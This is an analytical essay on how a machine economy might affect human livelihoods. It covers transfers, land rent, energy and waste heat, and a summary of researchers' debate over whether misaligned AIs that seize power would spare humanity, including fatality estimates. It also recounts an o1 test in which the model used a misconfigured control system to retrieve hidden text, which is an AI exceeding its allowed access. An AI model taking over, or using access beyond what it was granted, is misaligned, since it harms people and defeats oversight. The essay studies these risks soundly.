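People who own nothing could live on transfers, which would take a small share of output if the machine economy grew large enough. Giving $10,000 a year to each of 8 billion people would cost $80 trillion. If the world economy produces about $100 trillion a year now, that is about 80% of output, but it would be about 8% if output grew tenfold.

| Size of the economy | Years to reach it at 30 percent growth | Share needed to support everyone |
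|---|---|---|
| As today | 0 | 80 percent |
| 10 times | 9 | 8 percent |
| 100 times | 18 | 0.8 percent |
| 1,000 times | 26 | 0.08 percent |

These figures are based on $10,000 per person at today's prices. If food, housing and energy became five times as expensive, people who spent all their money on them would need $50,000 each to buy the same amount, and every share in the table would be five times as large.

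The danger is greatest early on, when the economy is still small. Patel asked about a "messy middle", a period in which AI replaces many workers but creates too little wealth to compensate them. Suppose a company replaces an engineer who costs $100,000 a year with an AI that costs $99,000. The engineer loses $100,000, but the company saves only $1,000, so even taxing away all of that saving would barely help him. If the AI cost $10,000, there would be $90,000 to share. Trammell thinks that AI good enough to replace huge numbers of workers would probably also make the economy much richer. Imas worries about a slow decline, in which people move to worse-paid jobs a few at a time, without the kind of emergency that makes governments act. This happened to American telephone operators between 1920 and 1940, when automation took their jobs and many ended up in lower-paid work.

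Even if supporting people cost little, that wouldn't by itself give anyone a reason to pay for it. Today employers need workers and governments need taxpayers, so both have some reason to keep people healthy and educated. Workers can also go on strike. If machines did all the work, people without property could rely only on the law, their votes and other people's goodwill.

If the economy were 1,000 times its present size, though, the owners of just 8 percent of it could support all of humanity by giving away 1 percent of their income. But generous owners might prefer to spend that money on something other than existing people. Trammell mentioned that a utilitarian who wanted as much happiness in the universe as possible might use it to create new happy beings. Such a person would never run out of uses for the money, and might think pensions for existing people were a poor use of it.

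The form of the payments matters as well as their size. Imas worries that people who depend on a government check are at the mercy of whoever is in power. He sees an advantage in giving everyone shares ("universal basic capital"), because shareholders have property rights. Trammell suggested that a government could buy the shares with money from a broad tax, perhaps on consumption. The shares would take time to pay off, so Imas expects governments would also need something that works immediately, such as a negative income tax, which tops up low incomes.

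Most of these proposals would help only people in countries that can tax the machine economy. Nigeria's government can't tax a data center in Texas, but it can buy shares in the company that runs it. Trammell thinks poor countries should start buying shares now, either through a national fund or by helping their citizens invest. Poor countries have less to invest than rich ones, so they would need to start earlier or get a higher return to reach the same income.

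Even if everyone received enough to live on, most people might be unable to improve their position. Talented people without money can sometimes beat much richer rivals, because money can't easily buy talent. They would lose this advantage if anyone who could afford the computers could run a thousand copies of the best AI researcher, and inherited wealth would count for more. Today's fortunes wouldn't necessarily last, because if AI made factories and software cheap to copy, their owners would earn less and the owners of whatever was still scarce would earn more. That would change who was richest, but it wouldn't give people who own nothing a way to become rich.

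Knowledge is the easiest thing for a machine economy to give away, because it can still be used after it is shared. Imas notes that open AI models, which anyone can download and run, might remain only six to nine months behind the best private ones. In that case, people everywhere could soon use very capable AI without owning any of the companies that developed it. He compares this with electricity, where users got most of the benefits, and contrasts it with social media, where the platforms kept most of the profits.

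But free knowledge is worth much more to people who own something to use it with. Suppose that, before the landowner sells the field, a machine tells the valley's farmers how to grow 360 sacks of wheat a year instead of 300. If the farmers owned the field, they would keep the extra 60 sacks. If they rent it and other farmers are waiting to take their place, the landowner can raise the rent from 60 sacks to 120 and take the whole gain.

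## Competition for land, energy and a habitable climate

Better farming methods help the valley's farmers only while they can afford a field. A machine economy could price them out without trading with them, because a machine firm that buys solar panels from one machine and sells computing to another still needs land for the panels. This could happen even if machines and their owners obey every law and pay the going price for whatever they use. In an interview with Newman (2018), *What if humans are no longer earth's most intelligent beings?*, Anton Korinek said that even superintelligent machines that respected human life would probably use a lot of land and energy, which would raise prices and make people poorer.

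### Wages and rents

Since the Industrial Revolution, investors have been able to build more machines but not more workers. *The Economics of Transformative AI* attributes large wage increases to this scarcity of labor, and says living standards in advanced economies have risen about twentyfold. AI could end the scarcity by making human-level intelligence as reproducible as a factory.

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, work out what would then happen to wages. They assume that machine labor M can replace human labor H one for one, so output is

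Y = F(K, H + M),

where K is equipment. As in Barnett's model, wages fall while robots multiply faster than equipment, and recover once each worker has as much equipment as before. What workers lose in the meantime, the owners of equipment gain. If people and machines can multiply every input in this way, the economy can grow exponentially without any new inventions, and workers end up no poorer than they were.

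If production also needs land, Korinek and Stiglitz conclude, as Barnett does, that real wages eventually fall. The landowners then take all the gains.

People need land to live on, so they can lose even if nothing they make requires it. Suppose a weaver earns $2,000 a month and pays $600 in rent. If machine firms and their rich owners bid her rent up to $1,200, she has $800 left instead of $1,400, although her wage hasn't changed. She could move to the edge of town for lower rent, but she would spend more of her day traveling. Korinek and Stiglitz expect this to matter most in cities whose jobs are in the center.

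Scarce land would also give inventors a reason to find ways of producing more from each hectare. Doubling a crop's yield has the same effect as doubling the land it grows on. If equipment and labor are poor substitutes for land, Korinek and Stiglitz expect nearly all innovation to be land-saving eventually, and the economy to grow only as fast as such inventions allow. They add that a superintelligence might remove one shortage after another, much as people have so far avoided running out of fossil fuels. That would protect wages if the inventions came faster than new robots. But they may come more slowly, because an AI can be copied in minutes, while a new crop has to grow before anyone can tell whether it works.

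### The return of Malthus

Korinek and Stiglitz argue that machines could bring back the world Malthus described, in which population growth kept most people poor. People need about as much food and shelter as their ancestors did, while the cost of a given amount of computing power has halved roughly every two years. If that continued for 20 years, the resources that maintain one AI today would maintain about a thousand, but a field would feed no more people than it does now unless yields improved.

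At first, people would probably do well, because machines would make other goods cheaper and mostly need things like silicon, which few people would miss. Problems would begin once there were enough machines to bid seriously for land and energy. A long period of rising living standards would therefore be poor evidence that the two economies could coexist.

The decline that follows doesn't have to involve famine. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that people today choose how many children to have. If housing and education became expensive enough, many couples would decide they couldn't afford two children, and the population would shrink. A survey that measured only what the remaining people ate might not detect the problem.

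### Taxing what stays scarce

Korinek and Stiglitz want governments to tax the owners of whatever stays scarce and give the money to those who lose out. A tax on robots leads investors to build fewer of them, but a tax on land doesn't reduce the amount of land, so the government can take much of the rent without reducing production.

If a government collects land rent and shares it equally, people keep their access to land however high rents rise. Suppose the valley's government collects all the rent on the field and divides it among the 31 inhabitants. Each receives the rent on a thirty-first of the field, which is exactly enough to rent that piece back. The piece grows almost ten sacks of wheat a year, and a person eats eight. If machine firms bid rents up a hundredfold, the payments rise a hundredfold too. Even a tax of five sixths of the rent would give each person just enough to rent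 the land that feeds them.

Collecting the tax would be harder than this suggests. Assessors would have to separate the value of the land from that of the data center on it, because taxing the building would discourage construction. Although the amount of ore in the ground is fixed, mine owners can dig it up sooner if they expect the tax to rise. And a country whose land is of little use to machines would collect very little, though its people would still have to pay the world price for wheat.

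Korinek and Stiglitz also suggest a human "reservation", which would work like a ban on selling the valley's field to outsiders. Energy needs a different rule because people use it up. People would need a permanent right to a certain amount each year, or an income that rises with the price of energy.

### How much land people would have to keep

Korinek's absorption frontier, the set of human and machine populations that could last, shows how much depends on who owns the land. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, gives a simple version in which people and machines make a single good and both live on it:

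Y = Tᵅ(AʰLʰ + AᵐLᵐ)¹⁻ᵅ.

Here T is land, Lʰ and Lᵐ are the numbers of people and machines, Aʰ and Aᵐ are the amounts of work each does, and α is land's share of output. A person needs sʰ of the good each year and a machine needs sᵐ. The largest possible human population is bigger with machines than without them if

(1 − α)Aᵐ/sᵐ > Aʰ/sʰ.

For the same upkeep, machines have to do more work than people, and the difference has to be large enough to make up for the land they crowd. If land receives half of output, machines have to do more than twice as much work as people.

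Suppose land does receive half of output, a person and a machine each need one unit a year, and the land supports 100 people without machines. Now machines arrive that each do six times as much work as a person. The populations that can last are as follows.

| Who owns the land | People | Machines | Part of a person's upkeep that wages cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, before there are machines | 100 | 0 | 50 percent |
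| People own all of it | 180 | 120 | 17 percent |
| People own half | 129 | 331 | 11 percent |
| People own 36 percent | 100 | 400 | 10 percent |
| Machines own all of it | 0 | 600 | 8 percent |

The machines nearly double the number of people the land can support, even though they cut wages by two thirds. People live mainly on rent, and could give up almost two thirds of the land before their numbers fell below the original 100. If each machine did a hundred times as much work as a person, people would need to keep only about 2 percent of the land to maintain that population.

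But the table assumes that people share the rent equally. In the second row, which is the best case for people as a group, a nurse who owned no land would earn a sixth of what she needs.

The example also has only one good, food, so better machines automatically mean more food. If machines improved only at making things for each other, people would have to farm their own land by the old methods. With 36 percent of the land, they could feed 36 people instead of 100.

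In Korinek's more general model, with many goods, both the human population and what people can earn fall toward zero as machines keep improving. He gives three exceptions:

- Machines never acquire property, so people keep everything beyond the machines' upkeep.
- Machines have no use for the scarce inputs that go into human consumption.
- Machines need something that only human labor can help produce.

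The separation argument relies on the second exception. The third would end the separation, because machines would have to hire people.

A fourth exception seems to follow from the one-good example. People who kept a fixed share of the land would receive more rent as output grew, so they wouldn't die out. Korinek's gloomy result therefore seems to depend on people selling or losing their land. He suggests this might happen because very intelligent machines could demand more than their upkeep for their work, then buy land with the difference.

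### What data centers use today

Data centers are the closest thing to a machine economy that we can measure. They used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That was about 1.7 percent of world consumption, which was 28,200 TWh according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*.

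Data centres' share of world electricity use is growing. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that their consumption rose by 17 percent that year, while world demand rose by 3 percent. The agency's newest projection is 1,000 TWh by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). That would be about 3 percent of the world total, and is only slightly above the 945 TWh projected in the agency's earlier *Energy demand from AI*.

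A small share of world demand can still be a large share of local demand. Data centers accounted for about half of the growth in American electricity consumption in 2025, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. Asianet Newsable reports that companies in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland plan far more data-center capacity than the grids can currently support. The Institution of Engineering and Technology's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030* mentions 140 proposed schemes in Britain that could together need 50 gigawatts, 5 more than the country's peak demand. The IEA doesn't expect companies to build all of this. But there are record queues for grid connections, according to Semafor's *Global electricity demand to surge through 2030, report finds* (2026), so somebody has to decide who gets connected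 first.

We can't infer from these totals what has happened to household bills, because data centers can raise or lower them. Suppose a town's households pay $10 million a year for power lines, and a data center arrives that uses as much electricity as all of them together. If the existing lines can carry the load and the data center pays half the cost, households save $5 million a year. If the town needs new lines that cost another $30 million a year and splits the total by consumption, households pay $20 million, twice as much as before. The town could instead charge the data center for the new lines. The regulator therefore decides what "paying for what it uses" means, and a machine economy could obey every rule while households paid part of its costs.

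Greater efficiency has not stopped AI's electricity use from growing so far, because people have run more tasks and more demanding ones. The trade publication Enlit reports that the electricity needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year in recent years, yet AI-focused data centers used 50 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024.

Today's data centers are limited evidence about a machine economy, though. They serve people and human businesses, so households that face higher power prices may also benefit from their services. Shortages of memory chips, chip packaging and power equipment also slow construction, and the IEA has lowered its outlook because of them. Its projection amounts to growth of about 16 percent a year. A machine economy would grow much faster only if it could quickly make its own chips, transformers and power stations.

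*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) projects that if AI's electricity use keeps growing 15 percent a year, it will match all other electricity use by about 2050. In the paper's simulation, solar panels cover Earth's land surface by about 2100, leaving no land for crops. The projection assumes constant growth for decades and seems to count all data-center electricity as AI's. The paper also lists reasons growth might slow, including higher electricity prices. The simulation shows what would happen if nothing limited growth, but farmers would presumably resist losing their land long before 2100.

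### The heat of a larger economy

Almost all the energy that people and machines use ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put the world's energy use in 2022 at about 180,000 TWh, an average of about 20 terawatts (trillion watts). Spread over Earth's whole surface of 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square meters, that is 0.04 watts per square meter. The greenhouse gases that people have added to the air heat Earth by about 2.7 watts per square meter, almost 70 times as much, so waste heat contributes little to global warming so far.

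If energy use rose to 1,200 terawatts, 60 times today's level, the waste heat would come to

1,200 × 10¹² / 5.1 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2.4 watts per square meter,

or nearly as much as the greenhouse effect that people have caused so far. It would come on top of that effect, even if none of the energy came from fossil fuels. Fusion power, for instance, would produce no carbon dioxide but just as much heat.

Balbi and Lingam estimate the resulting warming from the balance between the energy that Earth receives and the energy it radiates into space:

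ΔT/T₀ = (1 + 4Q / ((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1.

Q is the waste heat per square meter, S is the incoming sunlight (1,360 watts per square meter), A is the fraction of it that Earth reflects (0.3), and T₀ is the average surface temperature of 288 kelvin, or 15°C. The next table applies this formula to two rates of growth in energy use, starting from today's 20 terawatts.

| Energy use | Warming from waste heat | Years at 3 percent growth | Years at yearly doubling |
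|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 terawatts | 0.7°C | 140 | 6 |
| 10,400 terawatts | 6°C | 210 | 9 |
| 21,500 terawatts | 12°C | 240 | 10 |

Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that rapid warming of about 6°C could collapse biodiversity worldwide, and that 12°C could make large parts of Earth uninhabitable for people. When they tested their deliberately simple formula on a smaller amount of heat, it gave somewhat less warming than detailed climate simulations.

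At 3 percent growth, people would have more than a century to notice the problem and respond. If the economy doubled every year, it would go from causing 0.7°C of eventual warming to causing 12°C in only four years. Because the oceans take time to warm, measured temperatures would understate the warming to come. At the monthly doubling that Hanson considers possible for an em economy, the conditions in the first row of the table would arrive in six months.

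The table assumes that total energy use grows at these rates, but a machine economy would start smaller. Data centers used an average of about 55 gigawatts in 2025. If that use alone doubled every year, it would reach 1,200 terawatts after about 14 years. If it grew by 17 percent a year, as it did in 2025, it would take about 64 years. Making machines ten times as efficient would delay reaching the limit by 78 years at 3 percent growth, but by just over three years if energy use doubled every year.

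Solar power on the ground adds less heat, because most of the sunlight would have warmed Earth anyway, and only the part Earth would have reflected is extra. Balbi and Lingam calculate that with perfect panels, the extra heat would be 30 percent of the energy produced. Real panels turn only a fraction of the sunlight into electricity, so they need more area for the same output, which could cancel the heat advantage entirely. Solar power also takes more land. At an average of 40 watts of electricity per square meter, 1,200 terawatts would require 30 million square kilometers of panels, about a fifth of Earth's land.

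Heat would become a problem long before fuel ran out. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that fusion fuel from seawater could last until about 2200 in their simulation. But by their formula, energy use would have brought Earth's surface to the boiling point of water many decades earlier.

### Moving industry into space

People often reply that heavy industry would leave Earth before it did this much damage. Nachtrieb and Smith call solar collection in space "the obvious next step" and mention that SpaceX has applied for permission to launch AI data centers into orbit. Smith works at Blue Origin, which also builds rockets. Machines in orbit could radiate their heat straight into space and would take up no farmland.

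But the machines that use the power would have to move to space too. Balbi and Lingam point out that if satellites collected sunlight that would have missed Earth and beamed the energy down, it would heat Earth just as fusion would.

Launching everything from Earth would take an enormous number of flights. Suppose a data center in orbit weighs 10 kilograms per kilowatt, including its solar panels and radiators, and a rocket carries 100 tonnes. If the economy's power use reached 1,200 terawatts and then doubled again within a year, putting the added capacity in orbit would take 120 million launches, or about 330,000 a day. At 3 percent growth, the first year's addition would still take about 10,000 launches a day.

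The reply is much more plausible if machines can build most of what they need in space from material on the Moon or the asteroids. They would then have to launch only a first set of mines, chip factories and power stations that could make more of themselves. People and machines on Earth would still have to design and build this equipment, along with the rockets, launch sites and fuel plants. This work would use the same land and power grids as everything else, though a small first factory might need very little of either.

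But a small factory in space also needs time to catch up with the economy on Earth. If it started with 10 megawatts of power and doubled every year, it would take about 27 years to reach 1,200 terawatts. If the economy on Earth also doubled every year, it would reach that level in six years. For the factory to catch up, it would have to start much earlier or grow much faster, or growth on Earth would have to slow.

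Companies that obey the law would have little reason to limit their growth to protect the climate unless the law charged them for the heat they release. A firm can pay for its land, fuel and equipment but not for the warming it causes, as companies have long done with carbon dioxide. Governments could limit total waste heat and auction permits. A limit of 0.5 watts per square meter, for example, would allow about 255 terawatts, almost 13 times today's energy use. Permits would be scarce, like land, so the revenue could support people as a tax on rent would. As the price of permits rose, more companies would find it cheaper to build in space. The limit would have to cover every country with room for power stations, because heat released in one warms the others too.

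## Whether indifferent machines would leave Earth alone

Rents, taxes and limits on waste heat protect people only from machines that obey the law. Machines powerful enough to ignore it could take fields, power stations and sunlight without paying. Some people who want AI developed quickly think the machines would leave Earth alone, because space has far more of everything they could use.

### More room elsewhere

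The Sun gives off about 380 trillion terawatts. Earth receives about 174,000 terawatts, and people use about 20. Machines might also do better in space than on the ground. A solar panel orbiting the Sun is never shaded by night or clouds, metal doesn't rust in a vacuum, and nobody lives there who might fight back. So a machine economy that could build anywhere would presumably build in space and leave Earth alone.

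But machines could use both Earth and space. *Can the AI be satisfied*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares this to how people treat chimpanzees. People already have plenty of land, but they still clear the forests where chimpanzees live because they can use that land too.

Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argues that an indifferent AI would take Earth's energy if it were worth more than the resources needed to collect it, however much energy was available elsewhere. Similarly, someone who finds $1,000 on one street will still pick up $10 on the next.

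Soares also considers the energy stored in living things. He recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning everything alive on a square meter would release about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on it. If that holds across Earth's land, the plants and animals there store enough energy to supply humanity for several decades at today's rate of use. Machines that captured all of the Sun's light would receive the same amount in about a ten-thousandth of a second. Living things would therefore be valuable fuel for machines that were just starting out, but almost worthless as fuel once machines captured all of the Sun's light.

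With the rest of space available, machines would still have reason to leave Earth alone if overcoming human resistance took more resources than they stood to gain. Matthew Barnett, whose wage forecasts appeared earlier, made this objection in 2024. The United States could easily conquer Costa Rica, for example, but it would gain too little to make that worthwhile. The argument is reasonable for land but weaker for sunlight, which machines could block from millions of kilometers away without fighting anyone on the ground.

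### Seventy-seven dollars of sunlight

In 2024, Yudkowsky replied to the argument that space is large enough for machines to leave Earth alone. He considered machines that build a Dyson shell, a vast number of solar collectors around the Sun that together catch nearly all its light. The physicist Freeman Dyson described a way of doing this in 1960. If the collectors orbited closer to the Sun than Earth does, they would shade Earth.

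To keep Earth lit, the machines would have to leave a gap. Earth has a radius of about 6,400 kilometers and is about 150 million kilometers from the Sun, so the gap would let through this fraction of the Sun's light:

πR² / 4πd² = (6,400)² / (4 × 150,000,000²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compares this to about $77 out of the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, which he puts at $170 billion. Arnault would hardly notice losing $77, but he won't send it to you unless he wants to.

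He also won't buy a cookie from you for $77 if he can get one for less elsewhere. Similarly, people could buy their sunlight only if they used it to make something the machines valued more than what the machines could make with it themselves. Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee this, as the hot dog example showed.

Yudkowsky's argument depends on machines being indifferent to people, not on energy being too scarce to support them. At 100 watts each, 8 billion people need about 800 gigawatts. Even if growing their food took a hundred times as much sunlight, that would be 80 terawatts, or about a two-thousandth of what Earth receives. An AI that cared about people could look after them with far fewer resources than our solar system has, but having more resources wouldn't give an indifferent AI a reason to do so.

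Some readers objected that Arnault does give money away. One put his donations at around $100 million, so a prediction that such a rich man would spare something for the less fortunate would have been right. Yudkowsky answered that Arnault spends money on his own goals. If he spent $77 at a time on things chosen at random, he would run out after about 2.2 billion of them, and there are far more things than that to spend money on.

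People wouldn't be a random cause to an AI, though, because they would have built it and written much of what it learned from. This makes its goals more likely to involve people, but not necessarily in ways that are good for them. Sparing Earth also differs from Arnault giving someone $77, because billions of people could ask him for the money and there is only one Earth to spare.

Another reader pointed out that leaving a gap for sunlight would not be enough by itself. The collectors would have to get rid of waste heat, and if they radiated it evenly in all directions, Earth would receive about as much energy from them in infrared as it now gets from the Sun, on top of the sunlight coming through the gap. By Balbi and Lingam's formula from the discussion of waste heat, doubling the energy that Earth absorbs would warm it by about 55°C. The machines would also have to shield Earth from the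 infrared or send their waste heat elsewhere.

Soares expects that Earth would freeze if the machines' solar collectors left no gap for sunlight to reach it. Infrared from the collectors might prevent that, but Earth would still be dark, and crops can't grow on infrared.

### Would any machine want all of it?

A machine content with a few gigawatts would never build a Dyson shell, but Yudkowsky thinks at least one superintelligence would want far more power, partly because of AI companies' commercial incentives. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. Companies want AI that can cure cancer or design new machines, and Yudkowsky argues that training an AI to solve hard problems also trains it to be persistent.

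His example is o1, a model OpenAI released in 2024. In a security test, o1 had to break into a program and retrieve hidden text, but the program had failed to start. The model searched the network, found a misconfigured control system, and used it to start a new copy of the program that displayed the text.

Yudkowsky also doubts that an AI with modest aims would stay harmless. It might build a tireless successor if that were the easiest way to achieve those aims. An AI might also have hundreds of separate goals, and if even one were unlimited, more energy would always be useful. For instance, an AI that wanted to be as certain as possible that a proof was correct could always check it again.

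The o1 test is weak evidence for this. The model persisted at a task people had given it, and the task ended once it had the text. Persistence leads to unlimited demand for energy only if the task has no end, as with finding as many prime numbers as possible.

Yudkowsky adds that Stockfish, a chess program, fights for every pawn although it has no feelings about pawns. A reader replied with the example of HexHex, a program that plays the board game Hex. Its developers trained it only to win, and it often takes more moves than it needs once a win is certain. When they tried penalizing slow wins, the penalties either had no effect or made the program play worse. A very capable system therefore doesn't have to take everything it can. But HexHex wins slowly because a faster win wouldn't achieve its goal any better, and it still doesn't let its opponent win. An AI would similarly leave available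 energy unused only if it could fully achieve its goals with a limited amount.

Even if most AIs were like that, one exception could be enough. Suppose there are 20 AIs, and each has a 10 percent chance of wanting unlimited energy. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one does is 88 percent (1 − 0.9²⁰). The figure could be much lower if a few companies trained all the AIs in similar ways. The other AIs could stop the exception, but they would need a reason to do so.

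### What it would cost to spare people

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied to Soares in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*. He thinks an AI takeover could easily kill billions of people, but that Soares explains the danger badly. He estimates that killing everyone would increase the machines' resources by only a billionth to a trillionth.

Most of that gain would come from saving time. Machines that wanted as much matter and energy as possible would eventually set out for other galaxies. Because the universe is expanding, more galaxies move permanently out of reach the longer the machines wait. Christiano guesses that keeping Earth livable would delay them by closer to a month than a year. If we assume for simplicity that everything they could reach becomes unreachable at a steady rate over 10 billion years, a month's delay would lose them one part in 120 billion,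 which is within his range.

Leaving Earth alone would take so few of an AI's resources that even a very weak preference could decide what happens. A trillionth of the world's yearly output is about $100, and Christiano points out that humanity would spend far more than that to protect the environment, help aliens or treat fictional characters well. But an AI that slightly disliked people, or that wanted to turn Earth in particular into a giant data center, might kill them even though it would gain almost no resources.

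Christiano considers rapid industrialization a more plausible danger than a Dyson shell. Factories that grew as fast as possible could ruin the climate long before anyone enclosed the Sun. In the earlier waste-heat calculation, energy use that doubled every year warmed Earth by 12°C after ten years. To spare people, machines would have to slow down or change their plans while most of their industry was still on Earth, because leaving a gap in the shell later would not help if everyone had already died.

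An AI racing others could also lose much more than a billionth by slowing down. If AI economies doubled every month, an AI that paused for a month to move people to safety would end up with an economy half the size of that of a rival that kept going. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, lists such a race as one reason why an AI that cared slightly about people might still let them die. Another is impatience, since a month's delay could matter a lot to an AI that mainly wanted results soon. An AI might also never get around to moving people to safety. Greenblatt notes that human organizations are bad at small, inexpensive tasks unrelated to their main work.

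Soares had also suggested that killing people would be easier than watching them to make sure they didn't build a rival AI. Carl Shulman, a researcher who agreed with almost all of Christiano's comment, replied that several superintelligent AI guards for every person would not use much energy compared with what keeps the person alive. For example, if each person and each of their three guards needed 100 watts, 8 billion people and their guards would need 3.2 terawatts, which is less than a hundred-trillionth of the Sun's output.

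Shulman also objected to telling people that AI would almost certainly kill them if that isn't true. He wrote that most people care much more about whether they and their families will die than about who controls distant galaxies. Soares denied misleading anyone and said his post was only about an AI completely indifferent to people.

### How likely is indifference?

Like Soares, Greenblatt expects that everyone would die if AIs had nearly all the power and neither their own goals nor anyone else gave them a reason to keep people alive. The two disagree about how likely AIs are to lack such a reason.

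Christiano bases part of his case on people, the one highly intelligent species we can observe. He estimates that they would spend more than a millionth of their resources on what weaker creatures want, although evolution had no aim of making them kind. An AI that learned from human writing, and whose developers rewarded it for treating people well, might be slightly kind too. One species is not much evidence, but Christiano thinks it is enough to make it strange to be very confident that AI would be a million times less kind than people.

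Soares replied that an AI could care about people in many ways, most of which would not protect the people alive now. An AI that liked something about people might replace them with beings that had more of it, just as a gardener who loves wild roses might breed bigger ones and dig up the originals. Soares counts that as killing people. Christiano answered that people trying to help another species would notice if it hated the result, and would try something else. Soares conceded in the same exchange that an AI might keep people alive and change them to suit its preferences.

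An AI could also care too little about people to spare them, even if that took only a tiny share of its resources. A reader of Greenblatt's notes pointed out that a billionth of everything the machines could reach might be an entire galaxy. Suppose an AI values human survival as much as ten stars. It would give up one star to save people, but not a galaxy of a hundred billion stars, however many other galaxies it had. Greenblatt replied that he meant an AI that would give up a billionth of its resources no matter how large they were. He added that even people who mostly judge actions by their results probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. His example shows that this kind of concern is possible, but not that AIs would have it.

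Machines might also keep people alive because someone else might want them to. They might expect to meet aliens who would trade something for living humans, or suspect that they were in a simulation run to test how they treated their creators. An AI that saw even a small chance of a large reward might use a billionth of its resources to keep people alive.

But another reader of Greenblatt's notes pointed out that some aliens might prefer stored copies of human brains to a living population. Stored copies would also be easier to keep until a buyer came along. If the machines expected such customers, they might scan the nurse's brain and let her die.

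### Estimates of how many people would die

Several people in this debate have estimated what would happen if misaligned AIs, whose goals conflict with what their developers intended, seized nearly all power. These estimates are personal guesses, and Greenblatt describes his notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative.

John Clark Levin, who replied to Greenblatt in 2026, expects either few people or almost everyone to die. He compares this to fatal airliner accidents, about half of which kill everyone on board, while only a few kill around half the people on board. If machines started to boil the oceans, people would fight back, and Levin expects they would either win or be wiped out. He also doubts that a rogue AI would carefully work out how many galaxies it would lose by sparing people, because today's AIs defy people mostly when they have lapsed into an irrational or malicious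 persona.

| Forecaster | Date | If misaligned AIs took over |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 2023 | About a 50 percent chance that billions of people die |
| Greenblatt | 2023 | A 50 percent chance that more than 99 percent of people die, including a 33 percent chance that everyone does |
| Greenblatt | Later edit | A 40 percent chance that more than half die, and a 20 percent chance that more than 99 percent do |
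| Greenblatt | 2025 | A 25 percent chance of extinction, with about half of all people dying on average |
| Levin | 2026 | About 89 percent of people die on average |

In his 2025 notes, Greenblatt expects about 35 percent of people to die on average if humanity avoids extinction. Combined with a 25 percent chance of extinction, this gives an overall average of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 51 percent. He attributes more than half of the extinction risk to industrial expansion and most of the rest to AIs that kill people deliberately, for example to take power.

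Levin also gives estimates that include the possibility of no takeover. He gives a 63 percent chance that superintelligence kills fewer than 1 percent of people, a 29 percent chance that it kills everyone or leaves only a tiny population in zoo-like conditions, and an 8 percent chance of something in between.

Greenblatt's forecast depends heavily on whether AIs would have any reason to keep people alive. He thinks there is an 85 percent chance that they would have at least a slight reason, and an 80 percent chance that a slight reason would be enough. Together, these give a nearly 70 percent chance that a slight reason saves people. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, in the version published by Greenblatt's employer, Redwood Research, put the first number at no more than 10 to 15 percent. Replacing 85 percent with 15 percent lowers the combined chance to 12 percent.

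In a later comment, Greenblatt gave about a 35 percent chance that AIs would care enough about people themselves. He gave about a 75 percent chance that others would offer the AIs enough in trade to make sparing people worthwhile, as long as the AIs were interested in such deals and nobody offered more for something else. If that condition holds and the two chances are independent, the probability of at least one is 84 percent (1 − 0.65 × 0.25). Without such trade, it is 35 percent, so more than half of his optimism on this point depends on beings that nobody has ever observed.

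Discussion of his notes made Greenblatt somewhat more pessimistic. He had estimated about a 25 percent chance that industrial expansion would kill a large fraction of people. He later estimated about a 35 percent chance that it would kill more than half of people or do something equally bad to them.

### Spared but not unaffected

Surviving a takeover could mean very different things. According to Greenblatt, the way to preserve people that takes the fewest resources might be to upload them, turning them into something like Hanson's ems. This might use only a trillionth of the machines' resources. Greenblatt doesn't count uploading as death if the people agree to it or would accept it after thinking it over, but many people would still consider it death.

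Keeping people's bodies alive would take the machines slightly more effort. Greenblatt thinks that putting people in shelters while the oceans boil outside would probably delay the machines by less than a month. Preserving Earth would probably delay them by less than a year and, in his view, use less than a billionth of their resources. But an AI that only wanted humans to exist would have no reason to go beyond the easiest of these options.

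People might be comfortable if the machines chose to preserve Earth. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that advanced superintelligences could easily keep humanity alive and would have no practical use for it. They would therefore have no reason to mistreat people the way factory farms mistreat animals, whose suffering is a side effect of producing something useful. The essay still predicts that people will be permanently disempowered.

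Suppose machines kill most of humanity as their factories spread but preserve the valley with its farmers, weavers and nurse. They leave a gap in the Dyson shell so that the wheat can grow, and they send medicine for the sick. The villagers survive and may live longer than their parents did. But guards stop them from building another AI, and the machines can close the gap at any time. The villagers can still elect a council, but it has no control over the guards or the sunlight.

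## Dependence on machines for essential goods and for political power

The villagers in the preserved valley depend on machines for their sunlight. People could become nearly as dependent without any takeover, just by buying what machines sell. The more of their abundance comes from machines, the less separate they are and the more they stand to lose, so living well beside machines is in tension with remaining unaffected by them.

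Suppose the human economy provides the nurse with 100 units of goods a year. Machines then sell goods so cheaply that she can have 1,000 units, and many farms, clinics and workshops lose their customers and close. After thirty years, the human economy produces only 40 units per person. If the machines stop delivering, the nurse drops to 40 units, less than half of what she had before the machines began selling. The machines could also keep delivering but change their terms, and she would be materially better off accepting any terms that left her with more than 40 units.

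Ordinary trade carries a milder form of this risk. A country that imports all its oil can usually find another seller, and the seller needs the money. Competing machine firms would likewise give the nurse other sellers to turn to, unless they acted or failed together. But if trade with people equaled only half a percent of the machines' output, as in an earlier example, the machines would lose very little by ending it.

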